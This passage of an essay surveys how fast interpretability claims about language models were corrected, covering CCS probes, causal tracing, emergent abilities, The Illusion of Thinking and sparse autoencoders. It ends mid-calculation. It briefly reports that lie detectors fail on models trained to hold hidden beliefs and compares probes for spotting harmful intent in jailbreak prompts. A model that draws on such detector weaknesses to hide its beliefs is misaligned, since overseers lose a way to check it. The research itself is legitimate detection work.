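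About half a year later, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) made the first challenge, reporting that CCS and a rival method that uses labels both failed to generalise in very basic ways. To test the rival method, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects, using activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b. At the model's last layer, the probes scored 83% on statements about science. When the statements were negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the score dropped to 41%, worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

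In December 2023, a year after the original paper, a team at Google DeepMind showed that CCS had a problem at its root. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes–no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. Let *h* be any such feature, for example whether a question contains the word "banana", with *h* = 1 if it does and *h* = 0 if it does not. Now take a probe with p(x⁺) = *h* and p(x⁻) = 1 − *h*. Its loss on each question is

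[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0 = 0

because *h* is always 0 or 1. With 20 questions, there are 2²⁰ ways to assign an *h*, more than a million, and all of them have zero loss. The true answers are just one of them. Consistency under negation is a property of every binary feature, so it can't single out knowledge.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy.

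A less artificial distraction had a similar effect. When each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's tone. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes learned her answer on the questions those views applied to. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so chance determined whether a researcher would find the true answer or Alice's.

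The team also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, a standard, simpler technique for finding the direction in which data vary most. Emmons had already pointed out that this technique was 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns's own results. Both observations suggest that the consistency loss contributed little, and that CCS usually worked because truth happened to be the most prominent difference between the paired prompts.

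Later researchers have accepted the correction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by removing distracting features, and assumes that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) treats it as obvious that all binary variables have the consistency property. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS scored 67%, 63% and 53% on three benchmarks, while a newer method that also needs no labels scored 77%, 91% and 68%.

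Farquhar and colleagues also predicted that future methods would have trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. The prediction was about methods that don't use labels, but evidence from 2026 suggests the difficulty is wider. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. All the detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. Cooney concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

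Models may still have an internal representation of truth. Garg re-examined an earlier claim that probes trained with labels find a direction for truth. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier given only the wording was 49% accurate. Researchers took a year to establish that the CCS loss does not identify knowledge, but almost four years after the first paper they still have no reliable way to determine what a model knows.

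### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Language models learn facts in training, and some become outdated. In February 2022, Meng and colleagues proposed a way to find where a model stores a fact and rewrite it there. They find it with causal tracing, which has three steps. A researcher first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records its activations. She then adds noise to the words "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". Finally, she keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one position and layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Seattle" back, that layer seems to carry the fact.

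Restoring activations worked best around the middle layers, in components called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Meng and colleagues therefore chose to edit the weights of the MLPs. Their editing method, ROME, successfully changed individual facts, as did its successor, MEMIT. The natural inference was that the edits worked because tracing had found the right place.

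Eleven months after the first paper, Hase and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If the inference is correct, an edit at layer 5 should work better for a fact that tracing locates in layer 5 than for one it locates in layer 15. The team compared tracing results with editing success across many facts and layers and found them essentially unrelated. ROME and MEMIT edits often succeeded in early and middle layers even when tracing located the fact in other layers.

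ROME still edited facts, and Hase and colleagues still considered causal tracing a reasonable way to study where a model stores information. But their results undermined the idea that causal tracing shows where to edit. This matters well beyond editing, because a common argument for interpretability is that knowing where a model does something helps people to change it.

The result held when Hase and colleagues tried other tracing and editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. These checks all come from one study of models available by early 2023, so a more precise way of locating facts might still help with editing, and current models may differ.

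### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tests, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models, so a dangerous ability could appear without warning.

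In April 2023, ten months later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation. Many of the tests used exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) restates their argument in terms of a measure of the form *xⁿ*. If an answer is *n* tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability *p* regardless of the others, then

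exact-match score = pⁿ

Five hypothetical models, each ten times as large as the last, take a test of 200 questions with ten-token answers. Their accuracy per token rises by ten percentage points with each increase in size.

| Relative size of model | Tokens right | Exact-match score | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% | 6 |
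| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% | 21 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% | 70 |

The improvement per token is perfectly steady. On the exact-match score, the first two models appear unable to do the task, and the last step adds more than all the earlier ones together. The test also has only 200 questions, so the smallest model would usually get none right and a researcher would record a score of zero, although the model's true score is slightly higher.

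Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities might be a mirage created by the researcher's choice of metric. They found that most of the metrics used in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, showed no emergent abilities. They also designed experiments that made sudden jumps appear in image-processing networks.

This correction has fared less well than the one to CCS. Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some of the smooth metrics measure the wrong thing. One of these is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so that lower is better. Take a multiple-choice test with four options. A model that always puts 100% on option A is right a quarter of the time, with a Brier score of 0, and wrong three quarters of the time,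 with a score of 1² + 1² = 2. Its average is 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on every option scores

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The score has halved, although neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A smooth curve on such a metric can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to do so.

Du and colleagues also plotted abilities against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of against model size. Some abilities still appeared only after the loss fell below a certain point, even on continuous metrics. The March 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* likewise disputes that emergent abilities disappear under a different metric, and lists tasks where the jumps remain, including modular arithmetic.

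Another question is which metric people should care about. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that a metric has to reflect whether a model has mastered the task. By October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presented emergent abilities as a real topic of study and their suddenness as contested. The arithmetic above is beyond dispute, and the follow-up did settle that a jump in an exact-match score is not good evidence of a jump in ability. Its broader suggestion, that emergence is an illusion, is still in dispute more than three years later.

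### The Illusion of Thinking and a reply within the month

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave the models puzzles they could make gradually harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people who have to cross a river. They also compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

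On easy puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models can handle harder puzzles before failing but have the same fundamental limits.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared in the same month and raised three objections. The first was that the models had run out of room to write their answers. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, and the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The second was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of people, yet the scoring counted them as failures. The third was that a long solution need not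 be difficult, since a short rule generates every move in the Tower of Hanoi.

Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and a solution counts only if every move is right. The model would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10, and 0.03% with 13. Its score would collapse even though its accuracy per move stayed the same. A collapse to zero is therefore weak evidence of a fundamental limit, though the models in Apple's study may not have behaved this way.

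The reply also had weaknesses. Its human co-author credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, and thanked readers for pointing out mismatched parentheses in an earlier draft. More important, its objections apply to only some of the failures. If a move takes about 10 tokens to write and a model can write 64,000, a 12-disk solution still fits because it takes about 41,000 tokens. An output limit of that size could explain failures with 13 disks or more, but not with 10. Similarly, the reply showed that the largest river crossings are impossible, but that doesn't explain failures on the smaller ones.

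The reply quickly identified a real flaw in the scoring of the river-crossing puzzles and gave good reasons to doubt the broad conclusion. It did not show that the models could solve every puzzle they had failed, and its summary doesn't claim that they could. The summary calls for tests that separate reasoning ability from limits on output. A reader who followed the exchange for only a month could easily have become too confident in either side.

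### What made quick correction possible

Access to models and code helped in several of these cases. Nanda could do the work in a weekend because Li had released Othello-GPT and its code. Farquhar's team repeated some of Burns's experiments on T5, which Burns had used and anyone could download. Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30b, although they describe themselves as philosophers and not machine-learning people in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper.

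The claims were also specific enough to check. Burns and colleagues wrote down the exact loss that was supposed to identify knowledge, which let Farquhar's team refute the argument for it with a few lines of algebra. Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles with fixed rules, so a reader could work out on paper that some had no solution. Meng's work implied a prediction about which edits should succeed. In each case, critics and the original researchers could agree on what would count as a counterexample.

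Finally, the tests required few resources. Most involved training small probes, editing existing models or reanalysing published scores, and none required training a frontier model. All five claims raised questions about specific findings rather than long-term questions.

Nanda did his core experiments alone and small teams produced the other follow-ups, so the corrections did not require many researchers. More readers may still help, because they make it more likely that someone tests a claim. If each reader of a paper has a 1% chance of testing it seriously, the chance of at least one test is about 10% with ten readers and 87% with 200. All five claims attracted a great deal of attention, and less famous mistakes may be corrected more slowly or not at all.

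It can take a long time for anyone to run even an easy test of a well-known claim. In 2024, researchers reported that linear probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the model forms an internal picture of its user. Roughly two years later, Garg trained classifiers on the words of the same conversations, without any language model, and they reached 92–98%. The published accuracies therefore can't show that the model has a picture of the user, although it may have one. Garg's test took less work than Nanda's weekend project, and it could have been run at once because the model and the conversations were public.

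### The lags, and what they leave out

The table counts lags in calendar months from the first public version of each paper.

| First claim | Follow-up | Lag in months | How the correction stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly (October 2022) | Nanda's forum post (March 2023) | 5 | Held in several later studies |
| | Nanda and colleagues (September 2023) | 11 | Held, with a richer structure proposed in 2026 |
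| CCS finds what a model knows (December 2022) | Levinstein and Herrmann (June 2023) | 6 | Held |
| | Farquhar and colleagues (December 2023) | 12 | Held, and now taken for granted |
| Tracing shows where to edit a fact (February 2022) | Hase and colleagues (January 2023) | 11 | Held across the methods and models in that study |
| Abilities emerge suddenly with size (June 2022) | Schaeffer and colleagues (April 2023) | 10 | Right about exact-match scores, otherwise disputed |
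| Reasoning models hit a fundamental limit (June 2025) | *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) | 0 | Right about impossible puzzles, but explains only some failures |

Every follow-up arrived within a year, and the median lag to the first one is six months. It would be a mistake to conclude that the field usually corrects its errors that fast. The cases are on the list because somebody corrected them, or at least tried to. If *C* is the number of false claims that somebody has corrected and *U* is the number that nobody has, then the share corrected is

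C / (C + U)

A list of corrections shows how many false claims have been corrected (*C*), but not how many are still in circulation (*U*). Five corrections would cover every false claim if *U* were zero, but only 10% of them if *U* were 45. Adding more examples, such as the corrections to claims about sparse autoencoders, would increase *C* but provide no information about *U*.

The lags are biased too, because slow corrections to recent claims haven't happened yet. Suppose corrections arrive at a steady rate over the four years after a claim, and take 24 months on average. Someone looking at claims published a year ago will see only the corrections that took 12 months or less, and will calculate an average of 6 months. This affects claims from 2025 much more than those from 2022. But the older cases have a different bias, because people are more likely to remember a quick, clean refutation,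 which makes a better story than a slow one.

The lag between a claim and its follow-up also measures the time until somebody objects, which may not be the time until the field has the right answer. Schaeffer's follow-up took ten months, but the argument over its broader claim was still going on in 2025. Anyone who counts every published objection as a correction will overestimate how quickly the field reaches the truth.

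To estimate the real rate, researchers would have to sample claims without knowing how they turned out, and then test all of them. Medical researchers have come closer to this by starting from lists of highly cited studies. Garg took a small step in the same direction by applying one kind of test to four influential claims about language models. The claim about Othello held up in Nanda's version, and the evidence on truth was mostly favourable. The claim about geography held up for the world and the United States, but not for New York City, where the spelling of place names predicted locations about as well as the best probe. The claim about users did worst. Four studies are far too few to give a rate, and these are too famous to be representative, but a sample like this can at least include claims that nobody had yet corrected.

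## What did the sparse autoencoder wave settle?

The follow-ups in those five cases each tested a specific claim. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) wave instead concerned a tool that people hoped to use for many purposes, from detecting harmful requests to listing everything a model represents. Researchers quickly found good reasons to give up some of those hopes, but the first conclusions about others have already needed revision.

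### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a list of activations *x* and calculates how strongly each latent is present:

zᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here *eᵢ* is the latent's reading direction, *bᵢ* is an offset, and σ turns small values into zeros. The decoder has a second direction for each latent, the writing direction *dᵢ*, which is the dictionary entry in the earlier sum. Adding another offset to that sum gives the reconstruction x̂. Researchers use the reading direction to detect a concept and the writing direction to steer towards it. The difference became important when researchers disagreed about how well SAEs steer.

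Training adjusts the directions and offsets to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · penalty(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes using latents. Some researchers make the penalty the sum of the *z* values, while others count how many are above zero. Suppose a single latent, with a writing direction of length 1, should have a strength of 5, and λ is 1. With the sum, the loss is (5 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 4.5, so the SAE underestimates the latent's strength. With the count, the loss is (5 − z)² + 1 for any positive *z*, which is lowest at exactly z = 5. A third design has no penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents.

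The hope that latents would match concepts came from a theory about how models store concepts. A model seems to represent far more concepts than it has numbers in a list of activations. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that it could do this by packing concepts into overlapping directions, so that each number helps represent many concepts. If only a few concepts are present at a time, an SAE that has to rebuild the activations from a few directions might find the directions the model uses.

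When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained, a latent that helps with reconstruction lowers the loss whether or not it matches a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known directions. An SAE that kept 20 latents active at a time recovered 98.4% of the directions, but one that kept 50 active recovered only 23.4%. For a real language model, researchers have to guess how many latents to keep active.

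SAEs can also spread one concept over several latents, or a specialised latent can absorb part of a broader concept. For example, a latent for animals might be inactive on the word "dog" because a separate dog latent covers that case. A model may therefore be representing a concept even when the latent for it is inactive.

### The rise

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that SAE latents were easier to interpret than the output of comparable methods. Training an SAE also took far less computing power than training the language model. They hoped this would be a step towards enumerative safety, which they called an ambitious dream. It would mean having a complete, understandable list of a model's features, which could guarantee that the model would not do dangerous things such as deceive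 people.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published similar work the next month, and Kantamneni and colleagues credit the two papers with setting off the wave. In May 2024, an Anthropic team applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, and OpenAI researchers published work on scaling SAEs in June. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, in August. A similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1, called Llama Scope, followed in October. These collections let researchers study SAEs without training their own.

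In an update written while SAE research was growing, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The update also shows how quickly teams checked each other's technical ideas. Many SAEs contain dead latents, which are never active, and Anthropic's team had proposed an extra loss term to reduce their number. DeepMind's team found that this term worked less well than an existing fix, then modified it until it was competitive.

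Researchers were slower to check whether SAEs were useful. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, such as removing bias from a classifier, and two in which they had not. Each of the three positive studies covered a single example, and some compared SAEs with simpler methods more carefully than others.

### Steering: AxBench

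Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a much larger comparison, in January 2025. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue with automatic labels for Gemma Scope's latents. They spent less than a cent per concept to build 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The detection test also included deliberately hard examples that used a related word in a different sense.

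To test steering, they chose ten everyday instructions per concept. They used five to pick the best of 14 steering strengths and the other five to score the method. The table averages results over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. It uses the detection and steering scores described earlier, which have maximums of 1 and 2 respectively.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
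| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means, a very simple method, did better than SAEs on both tests. A researcher averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. For detection, even counting the words in a text worked far better than relying on a latent's automatic label.

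When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse, as the two SAE rows show. The linear probe was also excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAEs. A direction can evidently detect a concept well and still be bad for steering.

In AxBench, prompting beat difference in means by nearly as much as it beat SAEs, so the low SAE scores partly reflect how hard it is to steer a model by adding one direction to its activations. Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. They thought this explained at least part of the SAEs' poor performance and suggested repeating the test with better labels.

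### Probing: 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues added SAE probes to a practitioner's five standard methods. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but choosing it for those tasks slightly lowered the average test score. They had not expected much benefit in this setting, because an ordinary probe already has enough examples.

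The researchers expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, where a probe can easily fit accidental patterns in the data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have fewer such patterns to fit. To test this, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions, at any setting. They also tested probes on eight datasets that differed from the training data, for example in language, and ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

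One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE probe used eight latents, one of which responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked one improved the score on the changed data by 0.024, so the irrelevant latents had slightly hurt the probe's performance. An advantage of interpretable parts is that a person can see which ones look wrong and remove them.

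SAEs also helped find errors in the datasets, but the team could get similar results without them, for instance by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages on which it scored highest. The team did not rule out that SAEs might be useful for other tasks.

### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemma 2 9B to test SAEs on the safety task described earlier, detecting harmful intent in disguised requests. The prompts included harmless ones that looked harmful, such as one asking how many words were in a dangerous-looking request.

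Smith and colleagues used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the test on unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and included two jailbreaks and two harmless disguises that were absent from training. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts. If harmful intent is a combination of a few simple concepts, such as danger and violence, a probe on a few latents should pick out those concepts and ignore accidental patterns.

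The results were the opposite of what they expected:

- An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with a score of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.
- Probes that used only one latent could not even fit the training prompts.
- Probes that used about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts.
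- Further training of the SAEs on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did no better.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Reconstructions can therefore seem adequate when tested on familiar prompts and still lack information that would help a probe on unfamiliar ones. The drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039 with SAEs that were trained further on chat data.

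The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from data that SAEs had helped to clean. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problems without SAEs, given more time.

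In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it would deprioritize fundamental SAE research for the time being. The team wrote that its own disheartening results would not have been enough to prompt this decision without negative results from others, including Wu's on steering, Kantamneni's on probing and Farrell's on removing dangerous knowledge from a model. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet", and that SAEs and closely related techniques were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and plausibly never would.

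They planned to keep using SAEs as one tool among others, and were particularly hopeful about using them to explore mysterious failures in models. They did not advise everyone to stop working on SAEs. They declined to predict which flaws future SAEs would have, and said they might return to the subject if someone made progress on the main problems. They also became less sure of their test, because they no longer knew whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

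### How independent were the failures?

The three negative results, which appeared within three months, are weaker evidence than they seem because the studies had a lot in common. All three used Gemma Scope, so an unusual defect in it could have affected all of them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda also co-authored both the probing paper and DeepMind's post.

There are good reasons to think this explanation is wrong for probing. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 using another group's SAEs, which had a different design. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on more suitable data and still saw a gap. But Wu and colleagues tested steering only on Gemma 2, and selected latents using labels they themselves considered poor. The steering result was therefore easier to challenge, and the rebuttals concentrated on it.

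### Choosing latents by what they write

The first rebuttal came in May 2025, four months after AxBench and two months after DeepMind's announcement. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had chosen latents by the wrong property. Automatic labels describe the text that activates a latent, but steering depends on how the latent affects the model's output.

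To measure this, Arad and colleagues first converted each latent's writing direction into the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then turned the latent up strongly while the model continued a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". Of those 20 tokens, they took the one that the model now ranked highest and calculated

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it. Because the vocabulary is large, the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so a high score mostly means that steering made the model likely to produce a token the latent was supposed to promote.

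One latent was active on the word "primary" and had an output score of about 0.000005. Turning it up had no useful effect at first, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as it might after the word "primary". Another latent promoted words such as "hair" and had an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, the model completed "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Latents like the first were common in the early layers, and those like the second were common in the later ones. Few latents had high scores for both input and output.

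Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on the larger Gemma 2 model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

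Arad and colleagues described this as a nearly threefold improvement, but selection was responsible for only part of it. At layer 31, their rerun raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387 before they removed any latents, about three quarters of the total gain. At layer 20, the rerun accounts for about 30% of the gain. They suggested that their instructions may have differed from Wu's, or that the language model that grades the replies is unstable. Either way, scores from the two papers are not strictly comparable, including the LoRA and prompting scores in the table.

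Selection also changes what the score measures. AxBench measures how well a method can steer towards any concept on a list, but the scores after selection appear to be averages over only the concepts whose latents passed the filter. Suppose an SAE has good latents for 40 of 100 concepts, with an average score of 0.5, and bad latents for the other 60, with an average of 0.1. Its score is 0.26 on the whole list but 0.5 after selection. The higher score is relevant to whether latents can steer at all, but someone who needs a particular concept, and can't switch to one with a better latent, needs the lower score.

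Even so, the rebuttal showed that the original AxBench score underestimated SAEs. Part of their apparent weakness came from using labels that describe which inputs activate a latent to predict how that latent would affect the model's output.

### Choosing labels with the help of people

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels too, using the Stack Exchange tags mentioned earlier. For each latent and post, they calculated the share of tokens on which the latent was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share was above a threshold. They measured how well these predictions matched the real tags. After discarding tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches.

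To steer the model, Jørgensen and Hansen fixed the chosen latent at a certain strength, rebuilt the activations, and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only that latent changed. They tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions for each latent. They present choosing a separate strength for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but AxBench also describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, although with only five instructions.

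On several forums, the latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score from their procedure, performance fell only modestly. The small drop is a little surprising given Arad's results, and suggests that matching latents to human tags had already removed many of the bad ones.

Prompting still did better than steering with latents, but the gap mostly closed when replies were judged only on whether the concept appeared. The remaining difference came from what steering did to the rest of the reply. When Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. With a latent for China turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. They called steering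 a form of controlled damage, and that damage makes it less useful in a product than in research.

The automatic grading makes all these scores somewhat uncertain. When steered with a latent for cavalry, the model explained that "The horse is ready to eat" could mean the animal is hungry, and the grader gave no credit for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen found several such cases. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 well with Llama Scope, so the evidence that SAEs can come close to LoRA comes from Gemma 2.

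### Do human labels keep the comparison fair?

Using labels to choose a latent doesn't by itself give SAEs an unfair advantage. In AxBench, other methods also had information about each concept: difference in means and LoRA, for example, learned from labelled examples, and prompting started from the concept's name. An SAE whose latents have poor automatic labels has less information than those methods, and human labels help to correct that.

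The choice of concepts is a more serious problem. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the latents and tags that matched best, then tested those, rather than starting with a list and finding a latent for each item. Wu and colleagues had also used labelled examples to choose latents, and this did not improve steering, but they had to find a latent for every concept on their list. The freedom to skip concepts may explain much of the difference in results.

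The new concepts were probably easier as well. Prompting also scored higher on them than on the original ones, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model may understand simple tags such as "baseball" better than Neuronpedia's longer descriptions. LoRA might have scored higher on the new concepts for the same reason, but they took its score from AxBench instead of training it on them. Their SAEs therefore matched a score that LoRA had achieved on a different and possibly harder test. A fair comparison would fix the concepts in advance, give every method the same labelled examples, and count a missing latent as a failure.

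Relying on human labels also gives up part of what made SAEs attractive, their ability to find concepts nobody had thought to look for. Stack Exchange has tags for baseball and dinosaurs, but no dataset has labels for an unknown form of deception. A researcher who already has labelled examples of a concept can use difference in means or a linear probe without training an SAE. But researchers can use one labelled dataset to name many latents at once, and those names may then help with questions that the dataset was not about.

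### What researchers have done with SAEs since

SAE research continued after DeepMind's announcement. Lamsiyah's survey includes several studies from August and September 2026, many of them on practical language processing. Researchers have used SAEs to detect unsupported answers, improve search queries, remove unwanted knowledge from models and change how models reason. One group removed the latents for language identity from a multilingual search system so that documents with the same meaning would match across languages. Others strengthened language identity to make a model answer in a chosen language.

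Steering results still conflict. In the test of controlling a model's language, difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the original activations and 42.3 when applied through an SAE. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) reports better results with SAEs. In its test of changing the sentiment of Llama 2 7B's text, the success rate was 38% without steering, 45% with difference in means and 66% with the best existing way of choosing SAE latents. The paper's own method, which adds latents similar to the top-ranked ones, raised this to 67%. On Gemma 2 2B, however, difference in means did slightly better than every SAE method on one of the three tasks.

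Liu and colleagues steered with a hundred or more latents at a time, whereas AxBench used one. This may explain their better results, but a mixture of a hundred latents is harder to understand than a single one. They also found that adding more latents eventually stopped helping and that randomly replacing some of the chosen latents sometimes improved performance, so researchers still don't have a reliable way to choose latents. Liu and colleagues' main results do not include prompting, the strongest method in AxBench.

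The details of a test can also change how useful an SAE appears. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of sentiment classification in which an SAE-based method improved the score by 37 points with one prompt and by 3 points with another. In another study, researchers repaired answers that distracting documents had spoiled, but they used the correct answer to find the repair. This shows that a repair is possible, but the method wouldn't work for someone who doesn't already know the answer. Some of the positive results for SAE classifiers came from comparisons with probes that read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes combine information from all the tokens, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank.

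Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a linear probe to detect a known property, and trying ordinary directions in the activations before using an SAE to control output. They see a better case for SAEs in discovery, or when someone wants to ask many questions with the same set of labelled latents. DeepMind held largely the same view in 2025. The question-mark latent is a small example of discovery, since Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. Kantamneni's results are a reason for caution even about discovery, because a simpler method can often find the same thing once someone knows what to look for.

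### Are latents the concepts the model uses?

Researchers originally hoped for a dictionary of the model's own concepts, but a latent can be useful without matching one of those concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering can confirm what a latent represents, because it tests cause and effect instead of relying on correlations in a particular dataset. Successful steering is good evidence of what the latent does when someone turns it up, but weaker evidence of what the model normally uses it for.

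Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the problem with work by Makelov and colleagues on patching, which means replacing part of a model's activations with the corresponding part from another prompt. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, *a* and *b*. The value of *a* differs between two prompts, but later layers ignore it. The value of *b* is normally zero, but changing it would change the model's answer. The activations for the two prompts are

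(a, b) = (1, 0) and (a, b) = (−1, 0)

Now a researcher takes the direction that points equally along *a* and *b*, and replaces the first prompt's component in that direction with the second prompt's. The components are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so this adds

(−1/√2 − 1/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (−1, −1)

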